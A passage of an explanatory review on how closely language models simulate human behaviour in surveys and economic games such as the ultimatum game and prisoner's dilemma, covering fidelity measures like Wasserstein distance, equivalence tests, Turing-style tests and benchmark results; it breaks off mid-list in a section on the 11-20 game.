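# How faithfully language models simulate human behaviour in emotional and strategic tasks, and how that fidelity is measured

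## What it means for a model to stand in for a person

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Since 2022, researchers have used these models in place of human subjects. They describe a person and a situation to the model, ask what that person would do or answer, and treat the output as data. Researchers now do this in opinion polls, economic games, psychology experiments and market research. A simulated participant is a language model prompted to act or answer as a person in a study would. Its fidelity is how closely its behaviour matches recorded human behaviour on a stated measure. The human data used for the comparison are called the human baseline.

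Simulating people with language models has had uneven results so far, even in surveys, where the method is oldest. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a commercial success in which simulated answers across 57 surveys about personal-care products ranked the products by purchase intent at about 90% of human test-retest reliability, the consistency people show when they take the same survey twice. The same paper cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results, some of which found that the simulations misrepresented particular groups. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a quick and a slow way of generating survey samples, and both produced samples that differed meaningfully from the human reference samples.

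### The founding papers

Three papers set the pattern. Two of them circulated in 2022 and came out formally in 2023, and the third appeared in 2023.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, worked with GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and turned each one's answers (race, gender, age, party, church attendance and so on) into a short first-person backstory. Then they measured how likely GPT-3 was to finish the sentence "In 2016, I voted for" with one candidate's name or the other's. They called the result a silicon sample. The backstories correct for the fact that people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then

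$$P(V)=\sum_B P(V\mid B)\,P(B).$$

The researcher takes the mix of backgrounds, P(B), from a representative survey and uses the model only to estimate how people of a given background vote, P(V | B). For the 2016 election, GPT-3 estimated Trump's share of the two-party vote at 43.2%, compared with 47.7% among the survey's respondents. For the 2020 election, which took place after the model's training text ended, it estimated his share at 47.2%, compared with 41.2% among respondents.

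Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, studied behaviour rather than opinions, using language models to re-run classic experiments on bargaining, obedience, sentence reading and group estimates. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, proposed using models the way economists use *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of theory. The researcher gives the agent preferences and information, puts it in a scenario and sees what it does. Horton and his colleagues regard this as closer to theorising than to collecting data, and say that results about people still need to be confirmed with human participants.

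### Building one simulated participant

Aher and colleagues simulated the ultimatum game, among other experiments. In this game, one player, the proposer, receives $10 and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, both get nothing.

The simulation starts with a persona, the description of a person that goes into the prompt. Here the persona is only a title and a surname, Ms. Huang for the responder and Mr. Wagner for the proposer. Other studies use much more detail. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that contain one real person's earlier survey answers and interview transcripts, which makes the simulated participant a "digital twin" of that person.

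The study's instructions come next. The prompt gives the rules and Mr. Wagner's proposal to keep $6 and give Ms. Huang $4, then ends where her decision should follow.

The model then assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Aher and colleagues compared only the two valid continuations:

$$P(\text{accept})=\frac{p(\text{accept})}{p(\text{accept})+p(\text{reject})}.$$

The denominator is the total probability the model gave to usable answers. For the best model in this test, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 2022, it was 99.5%. Many studies cannot or do not read these probabilities, and sample a single answer instead. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. At zero, the model always returns its most probable answer; at one, it samples in proportion to its own probabilities; and higher values make the probabilities more even.

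Finally, the program repeats these steps for different offers and names. Aher and colleagues tested eleven offers, from $0 to $10, with 10,000 pairs of names, and plotted the average acceptance rate for each offer. With text-davinci-002, the curve was close to the human one. Simulated responders almost always accepted half the money or more and rarely accepted $1 or nothing. With smaller models the curve was flat, meaning that simulated responders accepted very low offers as often as fair ones.

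If a pair of names made acceptance likely at $2, it tended to do so at $3 as well, so the personas behaved something like stable individuals. But simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies have found gender differences in this game, though not consistently, so a gap that large may well come from the model rather than reflect how people behave.

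Answers in a human sample vary mainly because the people differ, whereas repeated runs of one persona vary only through the random draw, and sometimes hardly at all. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 personas from socialist to libertarian and asked it to judge a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm. They tested four sizes of price rise and collected 100 answers at temperature one for each combination of persona and price rise. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

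For a task with several rounds, the program adds each round's events to the prompt before requesting the next move, since the model has no other memory of them. All of these steps involve choices. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) singles out four: which model to use, what temperature or reasoning effort to set, how much demographic detail to give, and how to sample answers on a scale. Two careful researchers could make these choices differently and get different simulated participants from the same study.

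### Base models and instruction tuning

The kind of model also affects the result. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given the words so far, it returns a probability for each possible next word. It continues a text but does not reliably answer a request. Argyle and colleagues used a base version of GPT-3, so they wrote the start of a voter's statement and let the model finish it.

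Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as an assistant. As Horton and colleagues describe it, developers first train the model on responses that humans wrote as good examples. Human raters then score the model's outputs, and the developers train a second model to predict those scores and adjust the first model until its responses score well. Nearly every commercial model has gone through some version of this process. Instruction tuning lets a researcher write "You are a socialist" and get an answer in that role. It also moves the model away from predicting what people write and towards giving the answers raters like from an assistant, which may differ from how a cross-section of the public would answer.

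In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared answers from 45 base and instruction-tuned models with human answers from 20 datasets. Instruction tuning improved the match on questions where most people agree and worsened it on questions that divide them. However, the researchers had to question the two kinds of model differently. They read the probability that base models assigned to each option, but asked instruction-tuned models to state percentages for a whole group, such as 30% for option A and 70% for option B.

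A model can state what percentage of a population would give each response without simulating any individual participant. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorBench*, tested recent models on both stating percentages and simulating individuals, and found that most general-purpose models describe a human distribution more accurately than they reproduce it person by person. A good score on stated percentages is therefore weak evidence of how a crowd of simulated participants will behave.

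### Six games

Much of the evidence on strategic behaviour comes from six games with simple rules and decades of human results.

- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A common version pays 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0, so defecting pays more whatever the other does.
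- In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of a sum of money and a responder accepts it or leaves both with nothing.
- In the dictator game, one player divides the money and the other has no say.
- In the trust game, in the version that *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024) uses, one player sends any part of $10 to another, the amount triples on the way, and the receiver may send some of it back.
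- In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot that pays out to everyone. With four players and a return of 0.4 to each of them per token, a token costs its giver 0.6 and earns the group 1.6.
- In the beauty contest, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all players reason perfectly and expect the others to do the same, they all choose 0.

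People depart from purely self-interested calculation in these games. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, collects the usual human results. About 37% of players cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and proposers in the ultimatum game offer about 40% of the money. In the trust game, senders pass on about half, and receivers return about 37% of the tripled amount. In public goods games, players contribute an average of about 38% of what they hold, and first guesses in the beauty contest centre on 37.

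### Five things "it behaves like people" can mean

Hullman and colleagues sorted the ways researchers try to show that a model is a good stand-in, and the evidence they found varies greatly in strength. Most of it supports one of five claims, which can all be illustrated with a ten-round public goods game.

1. The same direction of effect. People contribute more when they can pay to punish free-riders, and so do the simulated participants.
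2. The same average. Both groups contribute the same number of tokens on average.
3. The same distribution. Both groups contain the same shares of free-riders, of people who give half and of people who give everything. This is a distribution-level match.
4. The same individual response. If a particular woman gave 12 tokens, her simulated counterpart gives 12. This is an individual-level match.
5. The same process over time. Contributions start and change from round to round as they do among people, and for similar reasons.

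The first claim is the easiest to meet, and researchers often test only whether models reproduce real effects, not whether they also produce false ones. Hullman and colleagues cite a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the reported main effects. Depending on the model, simulated data also showed significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where humans had shown none. A method that finds effects nearly everywhere will also find most of the real ones, so the 81% figure alone is weak evidence of fidelity.

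Huang and colleagues report a case in which the second claim nearly holds but the third fails. They compared models with people on nine tasks drawn from economic games and a personality survey. On average across these tasks, the mean answer of Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, was 0.26 human standard deviations from the human mean, the smallest gap among the seven models for which they report this figure. But its answers showed reduced variance, with a standard deviation only 0.53 times the human one. They might be good enough for a researcher who wants the average contribution, but they would give a wrong estimate of how many people contribute nothing.

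If the matches were perfect, the fourth claim would imply the third, and the third the second. Real matches are partial, so these implications can fail. In the same benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked third of 20 models at predicting individuals and ninth at matching distributions, while Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, ranked 18th at predicting individuals and second at matching distributions. The rankings can differ because guessing near the middle minimises the error in predicting a stranger's answer, but a thousand such guesses vary less than the answers of a thousand people. Argyle and colleagues expected their silicon sample to match the overall distribution of answers, not each person exactly. GPT-3's vote for a respondent's backstory agreed with that respondent's reported vote in 85 to 89% of cases across three elections. For independents who leaned to neither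 party, the figure was only 53 to 62%, little better than guessing at random between two candidates.

The fifth claim can fail even when a model matches people at a single point in time. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran a ten-round public goods game with Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Human players start by contributing about half their tokens and give less as the rounds go by. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Adjusting settings such as temperature reproduced some of the spread in human contributions, but not the decline. The paper is a working draft on one ageing model family, so it shows that this failure can happen but not how common it is among current models.

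### Why emotional and strategic tasks are harder than opinion questions

A person's answer to an opinion question depends mostly on that person. The same is true of a choice in the dictator game, where the other player can do nothing, so the choice reflects preferences alone. *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023) uses the game for this reason. In a prisoner's dilemma, the choice also depends on what the player expects the other to do. A simulated participant can have the right preferences and the wrong expectations, or errors in both that cancel out, and these cases can't be told apart from the final choice alone.

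A person's feelings can change during a task. A responder may refuse an offer of $2 out of anger at the proposer, and in a longer exchange that anger can build, or fade after an apology. Most large comparisons do not measure these changes. Hu and colleagues included only single, self-contained questions in their benchmark, and they acknowledge that fixed distributions of answers do not fully capture interactive behaviour. A model could therefore do well on every question in the benchmark and still simulate a quarrel poorly.

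A simulated responder also loses nothing by turning down $2, whereas a human one gives up real money. A related weakness is that the training text records what people say far more often than what they do. Horton and colleagues think this objection is weaker than it looks, because the internet also holds records of purchases, ratings and people's accounts of what they really intended. Their reply is fair for shopping or haggling, which leave a lot of written evidence, but less convincing for choices that people make in the heat of the moment and seldom write down accurately.

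Aher and colleagues expected experiments to be harder to simulate than surveys because people's actions sometimes contradict their answers. They simulated Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience study, in which an experimenter told subjects to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. (The shocks were fake, but the subjects did not know it.) In Milgram's first experiment, 26 of 40 people continued to the strongest shock, and in the simulation 75 of 100 did. With samples this small, the ten-point gap could be chance, so the simulation did rather well on this measure. But Milgram's subjects made their decisions under severe stress, and a match in how many obeyed does not show whether the model would predict who would stop or what would make them stop.

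## How the distance between model and human behaviour is scored

Whether the ten-point gap in the simulated Milgram study counts as a match depends on the measure used and on how large a gap two groups of people would show by chance.

Suppose proposers in an ultimatum game divide 100 points. A quarter of the humans offer 30, half offer 40 and a quarter offer 50, while a simulated proposer offers 40 every time. The average human offer is also 40, so comparing only the means would show perfect agreement.

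### Five measures

Mean absolute error needs pairs. Each simulated participant stands for one particular person, and the measure is the average size of the miss:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert \hat y_i-y_i\rvert$$

Here $y_i$ is person $i$'s answer and $\hat y_i$ is the simulated answer. In the example, the simulated answer is off by 10 points for half the people and exact for the rest, so the average error is 5 points.

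The other four measures compare groups and ignore who gave which answer. Let P(x) be the share of humans who give answer x, and Q(x) the share of simulated participants who do. Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences:

$$TV(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \lvert P(x)-Q(x)\rvert$$

Total variation distance runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of simulated answers that would have to change for their distribution to match that of the human answers. For example, if the simulated and human shares for three answer options differ by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the distance is ½ × (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.5.

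Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each group with the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2:

$$JSD(P,Q)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

Jensen-Shannon divergence also runs from 0 to 1 when calculated with base-2 logarithms, and it is 0.31 in the example. Some software returns the square root instead, which is 0.56. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.22 and its square root is 0.46. The same data can produce any of these four numbers, so readers can't compare two papers without knowing which version each one used.

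Some studies use the older, related Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares P with Q directly. It becomes infinite if people give an answer that the model never gives. This happens often. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) found that all nine models it tested left out answer categories that respondents to the European Social Survey use.

Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, takes account of how far apart the answers are. If F(x) is the share of a group that answers x or less, then

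$$W_1(P,Q)=\int \lvert F_P(x)-F_Q(x)\rvert\,dx$$

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) describes the Wasserstein distance as the effort needed to turn one distribution into the other, calculated as the amount moved times how far it moves. Turning the model's offers into the human ones means moving a quarter of them down by 10 points and a quarter up by 10, so the distance is 5 points. This distance also equals the smallest mean absolute error that any one-to-one pairing of simulated and human answers could give.

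The deviation ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers vary less than the human ones. The human offers have a standard deviation of about 7.1 points and the model's offers are all the same, so the ratio is 0.

Two more simulated proposers show how these measures come apart.

| Simulated proposer | Gap in means | Mean absolute error | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon (base 2) | Wasserstein | Deviation ratio |
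|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always offers 40 | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 5 | 0 |
| Always offers 41 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Picks 30, 40 or 50 at random, in the human shares | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Moving the offer from 40 to 41 doubles the total variation distance, because no human offered exactly 41, but it hardly changes the Wasserstein distance. Total variation suits answers with no natural order, such as a choice of party, while Wasserstein distance suits amounts and ratings. The random proposer scores perfectly on every group measure but has the worst mean absolute error of the three, because its offers don't depend on whom it is simulating.

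Real models can behave almost as uniformly as the proposer that always offers 40. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared people with models in a game about a race to develop AI, where players choose between safe and unsafe moves. Human players' rates of unsafe moves covered nearly the whole possible range. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, played the same one of four types of strategy in 99.2% of its runs.

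All of these measures need a number or a category for each participant, so researchers studying a quarrel or a negotiation first have to convert the text into one, for example by rating the anger in each message.

### What a score has to beat

A distance of 5 points is hard to interpret without a comparison. In the example, a model that picked any number from 0 to 100 with equal probability would be about 21 points from the human distribution. Two samples of 100 people from this population would differ by about 1 point on average, by chance. So the proposer that always offers 40 is much closer to the human distribution than random guessing is, but about five times as far from it as a second group of humans would be.

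*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) calculates both ends of this range from its own data. The upper end is the distance between a uniform guess and the human answers. For the lower end, the researchers drew 100 bootstrap samples from the human answers, with replacement, and averaged their distances from the original data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the uniform guess scored about 0.2 and the human resamples about 0.1, so nearly all the meaningful differences between models fall within a tenth of the scale. Converting such distances into percentages or similarities can therefore be misleading. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, for example, defines "humanlikeness" as 1 minus the Wasserstein distance, which on data like these would give random guessing a score of 0.8. Hu and colleagues avoid the problem by building the comparison with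 a uniform guess into their benchmark's score. For a digital twin, the corresponding limit on accuracy is how well the person agrees with their own earlier answers.

The model's answers have sampling noise too. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* recommends repeated draws under the same condition before anyone interprets a difference between conditions.

Random guessing is also a weak baseline. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a stronger one in *Plausible but Not Valid*. They gave 37 language models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees, asked them to fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work, and combined six kinds of similarity to the human data into one score. The best language model scored 0.81. A Gaussian copula, a standard statistical method that copies the spread of each answer and the correlations between answers, scored 0.82 using only the data of other respondents. The real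 answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. For this questionnaire, a researcher who already had some human data would have gained nothing from the language model. The comparison is less informative for cases where no such data exist, because fitting a copula requires them.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Many papers test whether simulated and human averages differ significantly, find that they don't, and count this as agreement. But a test can miss a real difference if the sample is small.

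A small human sample makes it easier to report that a model matches people, because real differences are less likely to reach statistical significance. Suppose a simulated proposer always offers 42, 2 points above the human mean. With 25 human participants, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.8 to 4.8, which includes zero, so the difference isn't significant. With 400 participants, the interval runs from 1.3 to 2.7, and the same difference is significant.

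An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first fixes a margin ε, the largest difference that would not matter for the purpose at hand. The starting assumption is that the true difference is at least that large, and the data have to overturn it. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) sets this out for experimental effects, where δ is the difference between two conditions i and j:

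$$H_0:\ \lvert\delta_{LLM}-\delta_{human}\rvert\ge\varepsilon \qquad\text{against}\qquad H_1:\ \lvert\delta_{LLM}-\delta_{human}\rvert<\varepsilon$$

Two one-sided tests (TOST) check that the difference lies between −ε and +ε. At the usual 5% level, both succeed exactly when the 90% interval for the difference is inside that margin. With a margin of 3 points, the proposer that always offers 42 fails with 25 human participants, because the interval reaches 4.3. It passes with 400, where the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.6. That interval excludes zero but stays within the margin, so the proposer is both significantly different from people and equivalent to them for this purpose.

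The width of the interval depends on the noise in both samples:

$$\hat\sigma_D^2=\frac{\widehat{Var}_{LLM}(i)+\widehat{Var}_{LLM}(j)}{N_{LLM}}+\frac{\widehat{Var}_{human}(i)+\widehat{Var}_{human}(j)}{N_{human}}$$

Simulated participants are cheap, so researchers can add enough of them to reduce the simulation's sampling error almost to zero. Reducing the sampling error in the human data requires more human participants. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, calculate that a human experiment needs more than about 136 people in each of two conditions before any independent simulation can pass with a margin of 0.20 standard deviations. A margin of 0.10 requires about 540 per condition.

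The choice of margin is the weak point, since almost any model can pass if the margin is generous. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which studies models that label data alongside people, sets the margin at a fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.8, of the ordinary disagreement between human labellers. This at least ties the margin to a level of disagreement that researchers already accept.

Even with a sensible margin, a pass can be weak evidence of accuracy, because most effects in social science are small and a prediction of no effect will often fall within the margin. Shao and colleagues checked this with GPT-4's predictions of 156 effects from an archive of 70 US survey experiments. At a margin of 0.20 standard deviations, GPT-4 passed on 58 effects, while predicting zero every time passed on 72, including 42 of GPT-4's 58. GPT-4's predictions were still informative, though the pass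 count didn't show it. They correlated at 0.81 with the human results and passed on 16 effects where zero failed, when noise alone would have produced between one and two such passes.

The same pattern appeared with a much newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in simulations of two experiments that told people how many others support action on climate change. The model came within 0.10 standard deviations of three of the four human results on what people intended to do, but all four human results were so close to zero that predicting no effect would have matched every one. In one of the experiments, the message changed people's beliefs about what others think and do by 0.351 standard deviations, but changed the simulated participants' beliefs by only 0.065.

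### Indistinguishability tests

Another approach is to test whether people or machines can tell simulated answers from human ones. Researchers have done this in at least three ways, and the results depend heavily on the method.

In *A Turing Test*, Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT play economic games and take a personality survey. Hullman and colleagues describe the method as repeatedly drawing a human answer and a model answer and checking which is more common among humans. The Santa Fe Institute, where one of the researchers is on the external faculty, reported that GPT-4 was "statistically indistinguishable from humans". A University of Michigan news article by Jared Wadley noted that the model's preferences covered a much narrower range than those of humans.

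Both statements can be true because this test rewards typical answers. The proposer that always offers 40 never loses. Half the time the human answer is also 40 and the two tie. The rest of the time the human answer is 30 or 50, and the model wins because those answers are rarer. A simulation that copied the human distribution perfectly would lose a quarter of the draws. The test therefore detects strange answers, but it scores a model that always gives the most common answer above one that reproduces the variety in human answers.

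Human judges can also score how closely a model resembles a person. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), judges chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at once, then picked the one they thought was human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when its prompt told it to play an introverted young person who uses slang, and 36% of the time without that persona. Most judges made small talk, and the reason they gave most often for their choice was writing style. The test therefore measures whether a model can sound like one believable person for five minutes. A model could fool many judges by playing the same persona every time, so a high score doesn't show that it can represent the range of people in the public.

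Finding no significant difference between a model and a person does not show that they are equally convincing. In Jones and Bergen's study, judges in the undergraduate sample picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B as the human in 49 of 108 games. That is not significantly below half, but it is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 55%. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this problem, and included ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot, to show that their judges could spot a weak imitation. The result for GPT-4.5 is firmer because judges picked it significantly more often than the real person.

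A trained classifier is a much stricter test. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave a simple one completed questionnaires from people and from 37 models. It separated the human sample from each model's sample, with a median AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random simulated questionnaire as more machine-like than a random human one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A set of answers can be recognisably simulated even when each answer looks ordinary. In this study, a simulated respondent's answers varied less from item to item than a real one's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 points against 1.19. The test can be too strict, though, because a classifier may detect a difference that is irrelevant to the researcher's question, and a sample that fails can still have a usable average.

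### BehaviorBench

BehaviorBench is the broadest comparison that uses both individual and group measures. Huang and colleagues first posted it in June 2026 and later extended it to models released that July. Its human data are mainly 12,685 choices by 6,279 people on MobLab, a platform for classroom and research games, and 6,000 answers from 1,886 people to a public personality test. The MobLab choices come from the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, the prisoner's dilemma, the beauty contest, and a game in which players open boxes that may hide a bomb.

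Six of the 12 tasks involve predicting or simulating behaviour: a first move in a game, a next move given earlier rounds, a move given the same person's choices in other games, and three kinds of survey answer. Three involve inferring traits, such as age from personality scores. In another, the model plays the beauty contest to win against recorded human players. The last two test knowledge, with questions about research papers and problems from an economics olympiad. The researchers use mean absolute error or the share of correct answers for individuals, and Wasserstein distance for groups. They rescale game choices to run from 0 to 100.

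The evaluation covered 20 models: 14 general-purpose ones, including Claude Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and six that other teams had trained on behavioural data. Averaged across the tasks, the best model's Wasserstein distance from the human data was 4.6 times the distance between the human data and a bootstrapped copy of them, which measures sampling noise. Predicting individuals was also hard. Given a person's earlier rounds, the best model missed the next move by 17.7 points out of 100. Given only a person's demographics, the best model chose the right answer out of five 32.4% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

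The results for single games show why random guessing belongs in the comparison. In the first round of the prisoner's dilemma, three Claude models each had a distance of 57, and GPT 5.6 Sol had 43. These figures fit a human sample that split 57 to 43, with the Claude models always choosing the less popular card and GPT 5.6 Sol always choosing the more popular one. If so, a coin toss would have scored 7, a smaller distance than the 15 scored by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 general-purpose models.

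Huang and colleagues calculate the share of other models that each model beats on a task, then rank the models by their average share across tasks. Five of the leading models compare as follows.

| Model | Rank, individuals | Rank, distributions | Deviation ratio | Gap in means (human standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
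| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 9 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 4 | 11 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Centaur-70B | 18 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.38 |

The six general-purpose models with reported deviation ratios all scored between 0.53 and 0.70, while Centaur scored 0.93. Centaur resembles the proposer that chooses at random in the same proportions as humans, in that its responses have about the right variety but are matched to the wrong people. The resemblance is limited, because a distribution can have the right standard deviation and still have the wrong shape. On first moves in games, Centaur's average distance from human behaviour was still 16.9, whereas human noise accounts for 2.0.

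The two rankings differ because matching a group requires the distribution of behaviour in a situation, p(y | c), while matching a person requires p(y | x, c), where x is the information the model has about that person. When x contains little information, guesses near the middle do best for individuals but vary too little to match the group. A model can still do well on both, as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did by reaching the top three in each ranking. More informative data about each person should also reduce the conflict, because good guesses would then vary more from person to person.

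A fine-tuning experiment (further training on examples of a task) fits this explanation. The team trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B, on 649,394 examples from the same kinds of sources, then tested them on people who were not in the training data. Scores for distributions improved by 46% to 63%, while scores for individuals improved by 4.0% to 12.3%. A model can learn from such data how often people give half their money away, but it can't learn much about a stranger from a few demographic facts.

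### Results on newer models

More recent models still give less varied answers than people do. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 15 social science experiments in November 2026. They compared these three frontier models with Qwen3.6-35B, a smaller open model, and with Chiron, their own model, trained on human data that included other experiments of this type. The frontier models were further from the human response distributions than Qwen was. In one pair of conditions, each of the three gave answers with no variation.

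Reduced variance also distorts Cohen's d, the most common measure of an experiment's effect, which is the difference between two conditions' means divided by the standard deviation within conditions. If a model gets the difference in means right but has 0.53 of the human standard deviation, its d will be 1.9 times the human value. Ye and colleagues found average errors in d of between 1.25 and 3.90 for the frontier models, 0.80 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.22 for Chiron. By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect. These averages cover only 25 effects, and a few cases with almost no variance could account for much of the error, but the direction is what one would expect from reduced variance.

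Chiron came last on one measure, the F1 score for how well each simulation reproduced which results were statistically significant. It scored 0.68, while the other four models scored 0.74 to 0.79. F1 gives no credit for finding no effect where humans showed none, which Chiron did in 14 cases and the others in two to five. Because most of the published results are significant, F1 favours simulations that have too little variance and so find effects almost everywhere.

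## Choices in strategic games

In an early large comparison of chatbots with human players, Mei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in 2023. The human data came from 88,595 people, mostly college and high school students, who had played on the MobLab platform. The models received the same instructions as people and played each role in six games 30 times, for hypothetical money.

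Both models were more generous than the typical person. GPT-4 split the money in half every time, both as dictator and as ultimatum proposer. Many people keep everything as dictator, put nothing into the common pot or return nothing in the trust game, but neither model did any of these. In the first round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, 45% of people cooperated, while the two models cooperated in 77% and 92% of their runs.

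The formula that best predicted the models' choices gave equal weight to a player's own payoff and the other player's, which amounts to maximising their combined payoff. In the common version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players together get 6 points if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does, so a player who wants the highest total cooperates whatever the other does. Taken literally, though, the formula can't explain why GPT-4 split the money equally in the dictator game, because every split has the same total.

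Mei and colleagues treat repeated runs of one model like one person answering repeatedly, so they don't count the narrow range of its choices as a failure. It would be a failure, though, in a study that uses those 30 runs to represent 30 people.

Xie and colleagues, in *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (2024), concluded that GPT-4 behaves much like people in trust games. The match was weaker in the MobLab comparison, where GPT-4 usually sent about half its money, while people tended to send either very little or nearly all of theirs.

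Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, studied models of GPT-4's generation in games played over several rounds. As Teo summarises their results, a capable model did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but failed in the battle of the sexes, where both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. Two people can do well in that game by taking turns. These results measure how many points the model earned, not how closely its play matched that of people.

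### Cooperation in 121 games

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez et al., 2025) simulates a 2014 experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played for lottery tickets. Each player chose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In every game, players received 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one cooperated, the cooperator received S, between 0 and 10, and the defector received T, between 5 and 15. The whole-number combinations of S and T make 121 different games. Those with T above 10 and S below 5 are prisoner's dilemmas. When S is above 5 and T is below 10, cooperating earns more points whatever the other player does.

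The human pattern is a mixture of several simple rules. The team that ran the human experiment sorted the players by the rule that best described their choices. About 30% cooperated only when S was at least as large as T, so that they could never finish behind the other player. Another 21% cooperated only when S was above 5, to avoid the worst outcome, and 20% only when T was below 10, to aim for the best one. Of the rest, 17% always cooperated and 12% followed no clear rule. If everyone had kept strictly to these rules and the last group had tossed coins, 23% would have cooperated in the prisoner's dilemmas, and 94% in games where cooperating always earns more and S is at least as large as T.

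Cera Palatsi and colleagues gave the same games to three small open models, running each game 20 times without personas. They compared each model's cooperation rates with the human rates and with the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

| Player | Average cooperation | Mean squared gap from people | Correlation with people | Mean squared gap from equilibrium |
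|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | – | – | 0.096 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.402 | 0.031 | 0.89 | 0.089 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.722 | 0.091 | 0.70 | 0.182 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.568 | 0.065 | 0.79 | 0.036 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.500 | 0.096 | 0.78 | – |

The equilibrium matches people best on the overall average but worst game by game, so the average would have been a poor guide. Llama's typical error for a single game (root mean square) is about 18 percentage points, compared with 31 for the equilibrium. Some of Llama's error is sampling noise, since a rate based on 20 runs can easily be 10 points off.

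Llama matched human choices only after the researchers had reworked its prompts and filtered its answers. When they asked it for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. They repeatedly rewrote the instructions by hand, stating that the game had a single round and that beating the other player earned nothing. They had the model reason through the payoffs in steps, then used Qwen to discard answers with arithmetical or logical errors. The result is more convincing because they revised the prompts until the answers were plausible and fitted the payoffs, rather than fitting the model directly to human choices. But they filtered only the model's answers for errors, not the festival visitors' choices. They also simulated 320 games that people had not played and registered a plan to test those predictions on human players, which would be a much stronger test.

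### The 11-20 game

In the 11-20 money request game, which Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein introduced in 2012, two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive the amount they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a 20-shekel bonus.

Economists use it to study level-k reasoning, in which a player works out what the other is likely to do and chooses one step ahead. The level k is the number of steps:

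- A level-0 player requests 20, the largest certain amount.
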